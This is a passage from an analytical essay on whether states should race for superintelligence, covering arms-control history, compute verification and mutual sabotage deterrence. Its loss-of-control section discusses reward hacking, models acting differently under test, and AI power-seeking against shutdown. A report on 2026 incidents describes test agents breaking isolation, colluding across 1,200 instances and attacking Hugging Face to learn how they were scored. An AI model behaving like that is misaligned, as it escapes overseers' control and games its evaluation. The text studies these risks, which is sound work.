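Some realists think that states would reject many agreements even if they could check them perfectly. In anarchy, a partner that gains more today may be a stronger enemy tomorrow, so governments care about relative gains, meaning how their gains compare with their rival's. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, put this into a formula:

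*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

The value a state places on an agreement is *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* is how much the gap between them matters to it. If a state would gain 3 and its partner 5, *U* is 3 − 2*k*, and the state refuses if *k* exceeds 1.5. *k* is small between friendly states, but it can be large enough between states that may one day fight to prevent a bargain that would make both richer.

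American arms-control policy fits this fairly well. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an American website on military affairs, the United States has pushed for treaties that lock in its advantages. President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955 would have let each superpower photograph the other from the air. It sounded even-handed, but the Americans stood to learn far more than the Soviets, whose security then depended on hiding how weak their country was.

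Relative gains need not prevent an agreement, because negotiators can adjust the terms. If the partner in the example gave up 1 of its 5, both would gain 4 and *k* would no longer matter. Coe and Vaynman add that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, by treaty. But it is hard to find terms that both sides regard as balanced, and with AI each of the simple formulas favours one side. A freeze at present levels would preserve the leader's advantage, while an equal ceiling on computing power would remove it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* lists "concerns about unfair outcomes" among the limits on cooperation between competing states.

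### The Baruch Plan

All three obstacles appeared at once in 1946, when the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) is the fullest study of the episode written with AI in mind. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had warned Churchill and Roosevelt of a coming arms race in 1944, before anyone had a bomb. In January 1946 the American Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, and a group of consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer drafted a plan for the committee.

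Oppenheimer's group doubted that inspectors could reliably detect when nationally run atomic plants around the world diverted material to bombs. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium and thorium, from the mine onwards, and run every dangerous plant itself. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the group's report relied on transparency and cooperation for enforcement rather than immediate punishment.

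President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told a new United Nations commission that it must choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Under his version, states that broke the rules would face swift penalties, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Once the system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

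Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order a few days later. States would first sign a ban on making, keeping and using atomic weapons, and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Moscow later offered periodic inspection of atomic facilities, but the Americans thought this far too weak.

Neither side would go first, because the other could then break its promise. Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs. Washington could then have stopped halfway, keeping its monopoly and knowing more about where to strike. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the American half of the bargain a "pinky promise". Gromyko's promise was no firmer than Baruch's,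 since under the Soviet sequence the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anybody could find out whether Soviet scientists were building their own. Relative gains were another obstacle, because even after complete disarmament American scientists would have known how to make a bomb and Soviet scientists would not.

The commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended its chances of adoption. Talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

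Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the two countries had conflicting interests around the world. By the middle of 1946, about when Baruch gave his speech, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control. The Soviet Union had sped up its bomb project after Hiroshima. The episode therefore can't show that a sincere plan must fail, or that a better sequence would have rescued this one. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the failure to states' unwillingness to give up sovereignty. That was surely part of it, but it doesn't fully explain the failure, since the Soviet Union let American inspectors in 41 years later.

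The lessons Zaidi and Dafoe draw from the case are mostly about how governments behave. Proposals that would normally seem naive can become official policy when a technology frightens people enough. Officials who think in terms of national power may support these proposals, and their support may be essential, but it can also be cynical and short-lived. Secrecy distorts the debate. Policy comes more from confusion and domestic politics than from strategy, and a state risks losing ground by attempting cooperation.

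Zaidi and Dafoe also list ways in which AI is a harder case than nuclear weapons. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than an advance in AI. The value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can be sure of retaliating, while the value of AI has no obvious limit of this kind. But they judged in 2021 that the great powers of the day knew more about one another than Truman's and Stalin's governments had. They warn that they are drawing on a single case, and that historians have written far more about the American side of it.

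### Agreements between enemies

Less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had wanted to ban all tests, but it was hard to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes without visiting the site, and the Americans asked for seven visits a year when the Soviets would allow only three. So they banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory, and both went on testing underground for decades.

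The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), limited each side to a small number of missile interceptors at two sites, later one. Coe and Vaynman compare those talks with a similar American proposal of 1964 to freeze missile forces, which failed. They think the talks succeeded because by 1972 each side could use satellites to count the other's launchers without permission. The treaty also forbade the parties to interfere with each other's satellites.

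Satellites couldn't verify the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty's ban on missiles, because the missiles were small and moved around on trucks, sometimes at night. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, suspecting espionage. American officials then realised they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since it would have let Soviet inspectors near stealth technology and sensitive factories. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were hiding incompetence more than military secrets. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed monitoring a single production plant with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones.

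This was the trade-off's most important success as an explanation, because better inspection design made being watched less damaging. But the Soviet Union also got a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, between 1983 and 1987. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives more weight to such events. New Books Network summarises it as arguing that uncertainty caused by changes of leadership or social unrest can itself make arms control possible.

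Secretary of State George Shultz testified in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," but he thought the INF Treaty's verification was good enough.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. The great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them, and President Nixon reportedly said that if anybody used germs on the United States, "we'll nuke 'em". Effective inspection would also have meant gathering trade secrets from the civilian biotechnology industry.

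The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside nominally civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and the scale of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Tens of thousands of people had worked on banned weapons for well over a decade before the other side had proof.

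The treaties that worked covered things that one side could see from outside or verify through limited checks that revealed little else. They also required less than the Baruch and Gromyko proposals, which both aimed for zero warheads. In 1972 and 1987 both superpowers had thousands of other warheads, so neither had to disarm first, and no single breach could have decided the contest. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of 100 warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because the first secret bomb matters far more than the 101st.

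Harack and colleagues say that one could read this history pessimistically, as showing that states have restrained weapons they could do without or replace, but have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. If ASI is as decisive as people who want to race for it believe, it would be the hardest kind of weapon to give up. Harack and colleagues also offer a milder reading, in which very powerful technologies sometimes make governments consider arrangements that had been unthinkable. The Baruch Plan also supports this reading, although governments did not go beyond considering it.

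### What inspectors could check

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a dilemma for agreements on any technology with both civilian and military uses. States want to curb a costly military competition without losing the civilian benefits. Katzke and Futerman expect a state's ASI project to stand apart from the ordinary economy, but if it doesn't, inspectors will have to examine a great deal of ordinary business.

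Most proposals start with chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. With so few suppliers, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and governments could halt production as a last resort.

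Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are doing. A company would not want a foreign inspector to read its code, and an army would want it even less. Harack and colleagues propose a way for a state to prove that its computations followed the rules without showing them to anyone:

1. Equipment in the data centre produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for each computation. It works like a fingerprint: it identifies the data and the program without revealing them.
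2. Later, the operator brings the actual data and programs to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that these match the fingerprints, so the operator can't substitute something innocent.
4. The computers run tests to see whether the work broke any rule. The inspecting state can keep its tests secret as well.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

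This is a more ambitious version of the INF sensor. If it worked perfectly, there would be no trade-off between transparency and security for the computations it covered. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, even a strong temptation to cheat would then not rule out an agreement.

This kind of checking does not yet work well enough. The fingerprints could come from a feature called confidential computing, which some of the best AI chips already have, or from new equipment attached to the network. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and build the network equipment in as little as several months, but nobody knows how hard or expensive it would be to install everywhere. New chip features would take several years to spread and would also raise suspicion, because nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

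The report rates several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them:

| Agreement | If states began today (2025) | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Pool resources for a shared goal** | Yes | Yes |
| **Share knowledge of AI risks** | Yes, if the sender can tolerate misuse | Yes, if the sender can tolerate misuse |
| **Detect and respond to emergencies in computing** | No | Maybe |
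| **Regulate what data centres compute** | No | Yes |
| **Regulate AI-enabled weapons** | Very limited | Limited |

A treaty to restrain ASI would belong in the fourth row. That row's "yes" is a forecast that assumes political will as well as engineering. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also think that states could probably verify many agreements, even at short notice, if monitored countries took part. But they say the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research first.

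There has been some progress since. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the British government's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Each could inspect the code for a test, which then ran on private data from several organisations without exposing the data. Harack thinks people could use this approach widely now for commercial AI. But confidential computing was not designed to withstand a great power, and he says it might be foolhardy to bet that it would survive a determined attack by the United States or China, the two states that would have to rely on it. In April 2026 he estimated that a robust system would take a few years, much as he and his colleagues had in 2025.

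### What inspectors could miss

A state can't easily show that it has no data centres beyond the ones inspectors know about. Harack and colleagues suggest doing this partly by counting chips. The number of chips in the world is finite, so the more of them inspectors can account for, the fewer could be in use at secret sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten tried to find out how many chips would remain unaccounted for. The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million, but about a million might still be missing from the count of known owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large sites.

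Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough to run about 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. Four of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would prohibit training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table describes sites of different sizes and roughly estimates how long each would need for a training run, assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

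| H100s at the site | What an observer would see | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | A very large power supply and cooling plant | 3 days | 10 months |
| **10,000** | Cooling towers too big for the building | 1 month | 8 years |
| **1,000** | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 10 months | 80 years |
| **100** | A shipping container | 8 years | 800 years |

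These descriptions assume that nobody is trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state were, outsiders could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger one would be hard to hide. Several small sites might also work together. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train a model across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency.

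A cheat with 10,000 hidden chips could therefore reach a strict limit, while reaching a limit of 10²⁷ would require a site that is much harder to hide. But a high limit may not stay safe for long. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same level of ability, so the limit has to fall to keep prohibiting the same systems. Each time it falls, inspectors have to find smaller sites, and there are more places to hide them. Falling limits weaken chip tracking and the monitoring of known sites much less, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first.

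They acknowledge that their estimates have limits. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Whistleblowers might reveal what satellites miss, though the Soviet biological programme kept its secrets for a long time despite having a much larger staff than a data centre needs.

How much a hidden site matters also depends on what the agreement allows. A secret laboratory with a hundred thousand chips would have about 0.5% of the chips that Epoch counted. It would probably fall far behind if both states kept running large, monitored projects under shared safety rules. Under a moratorium it would have no competitor, so a complete halt needs much stricter monitoring.

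Detection is useful only if somebody acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is typically reluctant to respond to violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The history of the ABM Treaty gives this some support. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the treaty. The United States complained, but the Soviet government denied the breach and admitted it only in 1989. The six-year dispute did little harm, because one radar could not have protected the Soviet Union from American missiles. A delay that long could matter more with AI, because a hidden site with 100,000 chips could finish even the largest training run in the table in ten months.

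## Would the state that got there first be safe?

A government that does not trust an agreement or its inspectors may decide to build ASI itself, betting that the first state to build it will be safer than the others. The bet fails if a rival attacks before the system is ready, if the system does not give its owner enough power to be secure, or if the owner cannot control it.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

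Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would not let a state gain sole control of advanced AI. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that bids aggressively for sole control can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because the winner could dominate them if the bid succeeded, and they would suffer along with the winner if it lost control of its system. Rivals could start with covert sabotage and move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally hostilities unrelated to AI. Since every state can foresee this, none makes the bid.

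The usual trigger in this scheme is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the scheme, calls this the most plausible route to dominance. It also argues that promises would not reassure anyone. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use ASI only for peaceful purposes.

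If MAIM worked, it would undermine the survival argument in two ways. Bidding for dominance would be dangerous, because rivals would attack whoever was in the lead. A state could also hold back fairly safely, since it would not need its own project if it could wreck its rival's.

Many analysts doubt that it would work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, build on a commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and argue that MAIM lacks most of them or may lack them:

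| Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|
| A missile launch is an unmistakable line to cross | Progress is gradual, so no single step clearly calls for an attack |
| The victim can see the attack coming | A state might hide its project, or outsiders might misjudge how dangerous it is |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could help an attacker to imitate somebody else |
| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Nobody knows what would survive an attack that used advanced AI |
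| Retaliation is almost certain to succeed | Developers could rebuild data centres, move the work or put it underground |
| The weapons do not launch themselves | An AI system might escape its owner's control |
| Both sides understand all of this | Governments have not adopted the idea |

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, emphasizes three problems: the threat is not credible, intelligence about a rival's progress is too unreliable to act on, and no clear threshold exists. Credibility may be the worst problem. The leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, and the 2018 American nuclear strategy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

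David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks the problems start earlier, with the choice of red line. He agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that states will act to stop a rival. But in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he points out that waiting until a rival has fully automated its research means reacting at the last possible moment. An earlier line would cover ordinary products, because a model that is better at programming is also better at AI research. Abecassis also considers the proposal circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

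Abecassis also argues that sabotage delays a project without stopping it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. He would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where rivals can see what is happening.

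He is probably right that the prospect of a delay would not deter a government that believed its existence was at stake. But the delay itself might still ruin that government's plan. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States. An attack that delayed the leader by six months would erase the lead that was supposed to make it safe, though it would not prevent ASI. The leader could sabotage its rival in return, and the state that was better at sabotage might then win.

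Delaney's later review of the dispute for IAPS collects answers to some of these objections. One is that a red line can deter without being precise. No one has told Russia exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, but Russia would probably be bolder if its incursions always went unpunished. Another is that an attacker could start small, which would show the leading state where the line was and leave time to negotiate.

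Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect American ASI to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay American development by at least six months through attacks, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM restrains the leader as its proponents expect. The same estimates imply a 42% chance of serious attacks, and about a 17% chance of attacks that the United States defies. These are personal judgements, but someone who shared them could not call a bid for dominance safe.

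### What would make an attack likely?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, treats the problem as a case of preventive war. It examines whether AGI could tempt states to fight, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to others, and sets out the variables that shape this temptation. The newsletter Import AI summarizes the answer in the retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It warns that advisers who teach a government's leader how powerful AI might become may also make that leader readier to attack.

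Karl Mueller also stresses belief in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that the AI race would cause a war only if it gave leaders a motive and they concluded that force would serve them well despite the risks. Both conditions depend more on what leaders expect of AGI than on what it can really do. He adds that China might not want to attack at all. It could let the Americans do the pioneering work and follow closely behind.

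Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either power would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. A strike might not eliminate the programme. A state also seems unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. The best historical parallel is mildly reassuring, since the United States left the Soviet bomb project alone during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. But it later risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status the two powers already dispute.

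Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* raises a problem for the survival argument, whatever the exact odds. If rivals share the belief that leads a government to race, they have a strong reason to attack that government, and if they don't share it, the government has less need to race.

Mueller describes three ways for a leader to avert an attack: make it look futile, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive by offering transparency or shared technology. Hardening data centres against attack is an example of the first. But a rival cannot tell whether the leader is hardening them to survive an unprovoked strike or to make a bid for dominance unstoppable. For that reason, supporters of MAIM would rather states kept their AI projects vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favour resilience,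 which they hope would deter conflict without the dangers of an all-out race. Mazarr would combine it with mutual restraint and assurances.

Sarah Kreps suggests a faster, more open race to AGI. She thinks this would shorten the most dangerous period, the time before AGI, when states can only guess how far their rivals have got. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. Kreps's proposal would be more persuasive if racing made states more open, but Rendall and colleagues expect it to make them more secretive, and the history of nuclear weapons supports them.

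### Could ASI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Even if nobody attacks, the safety of the first state to build ASI depends on what ASI can do. James Fearon, whose work on the causes of war introduced the commitment problem, doubts that ASI would be decisive between nuclear powers. To gain a decisive advantage, he argues, a state would have to destroy its rival's arsenal in a single strike or build a nearly perfect defence against it, and he does not expect ASI to make either possible.

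To succeed, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. Better analysis would help with the search, but the attack would still rely on an enormous amount of equipment, any piece of which could fail. Suppose the operation has 1,000 steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, and that failures are independent. The chance that every step works is then 37%. Raising the reliability of each step to 99.99% increases that to about 90%, which still leaves the attacker with about a one in ten risk of retaliation.

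An attacker could improve these odds with backups, but the defender can add decoys. The attacker would also have to know the odds, and Fearon does not see how even a superintelligent system could estimate them reliably when nobody can rehearse the attack under real conditions.

Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably, a large attack can overwhelm the defences, and a state that could no longer rely on missiles would look for other ways to deliver its warheads.

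He also proposes limits that should apply to any machine. It could not break the laws of physics, know in advance which plan a general will pick by tossing a coin in private, or forecast events that depend on countless interactions nobody can observe. Even with an inspired design for a weapon, people would still have to build the factories, agree on thousands of small decisions and teach an army to use the weapon.

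North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that grew vastly richer through AI would have more tanks and factories, but it still could not safely invade a nuclear rival.

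If Fearon is right, the survival argument is weakest for the two leading countries, China and the United States. Either could come second and remain independent, and each would have less reason to attack the other's project. His argument gives little reassurance to a state without a secure arsenal. He also accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, and he expects the threatened state to respond with countermeasures that might themselves be costly and dangerous.

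Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence when people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be real even if it is hard to conceive of. Nobody could have described a virus before modern medicine. People who try to work out whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

This warning against confidence is fair, but it applies to racers too. A government that relied on ASI to disarm its rival would be risking its cities on a method nobody can describe. Fearon adds that if ASI could do anything physics allows, racing for it would make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it. The survival argument therefore depends on a system powerful enough to overcome a nuclear arsenal but obedient enough for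 officials and voters to keep in check.

### Theft and the intelligence explosion

A winner also has to stay ahead. A trained AI model is a set of files, and Wildeford and Delaney agree with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* that a determined state could steal one. Delaney later noted, however, that a stolen model needs computers to run on, and China has fewer of them. That would slow the thief down for a while, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make it possible to build ASI on widely available hardware.

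People who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, think that rapid progress would answer Fearon's objection and solve the problem of theft. In a reply to Wildeford and Delaney, a supporter of MAIM argued, much as Shulman had, that a short lead in time can become a large lead in capability if progress accelerates. A stolen model would then soon be out of date, and a later model might find a way around the nuclear deterrent.

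Expert opinion gives some support for expecting very rapid progress. In a 2023 survey of AI experts that Rendall and colleagues discuss, more than half of the respondents saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues also quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down.

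Even if progress ran ten times as fast as usual, a six-month lead might not be enough, because it would put a rival only five years behind at the normal pace. That is a serious handicap, but it is far smaller than the technological lead of 20 to 30 years that Aschenbrenner credits for the coalition's victory over Iraq in 1991. For six months to be worth 20 years, progress would have to run 40 times as fast as usual. Software might improve at that rate, but factories, submarines and missile defences probably could not, at least at first. The leader might therefore have to wait for its weapons while its rivals were still trying to steal its designs.

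The pace of AI progress also affects the risk of attack. If AI improves slowly, Delaney argues, the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate. If it improves very quickly, rivals may not notice in time to respond. If the change takes months or a few years, the lead could become decisive while still leaving rivals time to see it coming. A state that wanted to get there first without being attacked would therefore have to hope for very fast progress, which would give its own engineers the least time to check what they were building.

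### Would the winner control its own system?

Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the gravest danger of a race, and explain why it is hard to guarantee that AI systems will obey. Developers train these systems by rewarding behaviour they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Even when a system behaves well, its developers largely do not know why, because many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour later. Testing is of limited help because the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes act differently.

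Almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Rendall and colleagues compare this to realist theories in which states seek power because it helps them survive. They describe a possible security dilemma between people and AI. People might fear that the system was about to gain the upper hand, and the system might calculate that people were about to shut it down. Each side could then have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

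Nobody knows how likely this is. In the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be very confident either that misaligned power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

Models by Armstrong and colleagues and others suggest that racing can make the danger worse. Hendrycks and colleagues think that officials who dread defeat might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control, much as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" treated Soviet victory as worse than nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, had already suggested that an aligned system might not stay aligned if it had to compete with powerful systems that were not.

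Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable lead would leave time for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China will not attack in the meantime and that the American government will choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would make that choice, since it has announced that it wants "global AI dominance".

They also point out that a state can make its rival's system safer without building ASI first. No government benefits if its rival loses control of ASI, so each has a reason to share what it learns about keeping such systems obedient. The United States did something like this during the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would not remove the danger from a rival that ignored the advice, but it would at least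 not give the rival a new reason to hurry. However, the models of Stafford and colleagues suggest that safer techniques sometimes encourage states to take more risk.

### The incidents of 2026

Recent events give some evidence about how well developers control their existing systems. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

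The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. Rendall and colleagues cite both investigations, along with an incident report from the British government's AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to gain reward.

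A leading laboratory failed to isolate agents whose hacking skills it was deliberately testing, and identified them a week after the attack ended. This should worry a government that plans to rely on obedient ASI. A state's project would have more guards but also more secrecy, so fewer outsiders could notice and report a mistake.

The incidents are good evidence that present controls can fail, but a government cannot use them to work out whether its risk of losing control of ASI is 2% or 50%. These agents were not superintelligent, and their developer could still stop them. They were taking a test that called for hacking, which is different from attacking strangers unprompted. Learning how a scorer works is a narrower aim than gaining power or avoiding shutdown, and METR's finding does not show that the agents had either of those aims. Better isolation might prevent a repeat, but containing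 agents like these would not prove that engineers can contain something far more capable than themselves.

### An illustrative sum

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that if a state holds back, its rival has a 60% chance of building ASI first, and that a rival that did so would have a 20% chance of subjugating others. The risk of subjugation is then 12%. If racing cuts the rival's chance of being first to 40%, that risk falls to 8%. Racing therefore makes the state safer only if it adds less than 4 percentage points of risk from war and lost control.

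The margin depends on how likely the rival would be to use its advantage, and on whether the advantage would be strong enough to use:

| Chance that a rival who is first subjugates others | Danger if the state holds back | Danger if it races | Most extra risk that racing can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 3% | 2% | 1 point |
| **20%** | 12% | 8% | 4 points |
| **50%** | 30% | 20% | 10 points |

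A reader who agrees with Fearon would choose something like the top row for a state with a secure nuclear arsenal. A reader who deeply distrusts the rival and expects an intelligence explosion to defeat that arsenal might choose the bottom row.

War alone could use up the 4 points in the middle row. Delaney's figures imply about a 17% chance of serious attacks that the leader defies. If one in four of those confrontations became a ruinous war, racing would add about 4 points of risk, not counting loss of control.

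Loss of control could use them up as well, even if racing made nobody more careless. Suppose that any state that builds ASI has a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that everyone suffers if it does. If the state holds back and its rival has a 60% chance of building ASI, the risk is 60% of 10%, or 6%. If the state races, and one of the two is sure to succeed, the risk is 10%. Racing adds 4 percentage points because it makes it certain that someone will build ASI. If haste also raised the chance of losing control to 15%, racing would add 9 points.

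The calculation favours racing most when the rival is certain to build ASI regardless. Suppose racing then cuts the chance that the rival is first from 100% to 50%. If a rival that gets there first has a 20% chance of subjugating the state, racing lowers the risk of subjugation from 20% to 10%. Since somebody will build ASI either way, racing adds to the risk of losing control only by making the builders less careful, and the state can accept up to 10 percentage points of extra risk from haste and war. Much of the case for racing therefore rests on the claim that the rival will never stop. If an agreement could instead reduce the original 60% chance that the rival is first to 40%, it would protect the state from subjugation as well as racing does, without adding any risk of war or lost control.

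## Are the United States and China racing for dominance, or do they only fear it?

Racing looks safest to a government that believes its rival will build ASI regardless. If the rival would stop, or has hardly started, racing creates a danger that both could have avoided. Whether a race makes sense therefore depends largely on what the United States and China want, and on whether each judges the other correctly.

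### Two ways to misjudge a rival

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis compared two explanations of why conflicts get worse. In the spiral model, both sides are mainly afraid. Each takes a firm stand to protect itself, the other sees a threat and does the same, and both feel that events have proved them right. In the deterrence model, one side wants to expand. It looks for signs of weakness and takes conciliatory concessions as evidence that it can safely demand more. The usual example of a spiral is the approach to war in 1914. The usual example of failed deterrence is 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia and had to fight him a year later.

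The models imply opposite policies, since firmness makes a spiral worse and restraint encourages an aggressor. Jervis thought that each model fits some conflicts, and that people who argue about which to apply usually disagree about what the adversary wants.

A government unsure of its rival's aims has to weigh two possible mistakes. Suppose firmness towards a frightened rival would do 10 units of harm, restraint towards an ambitious one would do 40, and the right policy would do none. The government should then be firm if it sees more than a 20% chance that its rival is ambitious. An American official can therefore favour racing while believing that China probably does not seek dominance. But if an unnecessary race might end in loss of control, it could do as much harm as misplaced restraint, which would raise the threshold to 50%. The calculation also assumes that the rival's aims are fixed,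 but in a spiral, firmness can turn a cautious rival into a dangerous one.

### What American leaders say they want

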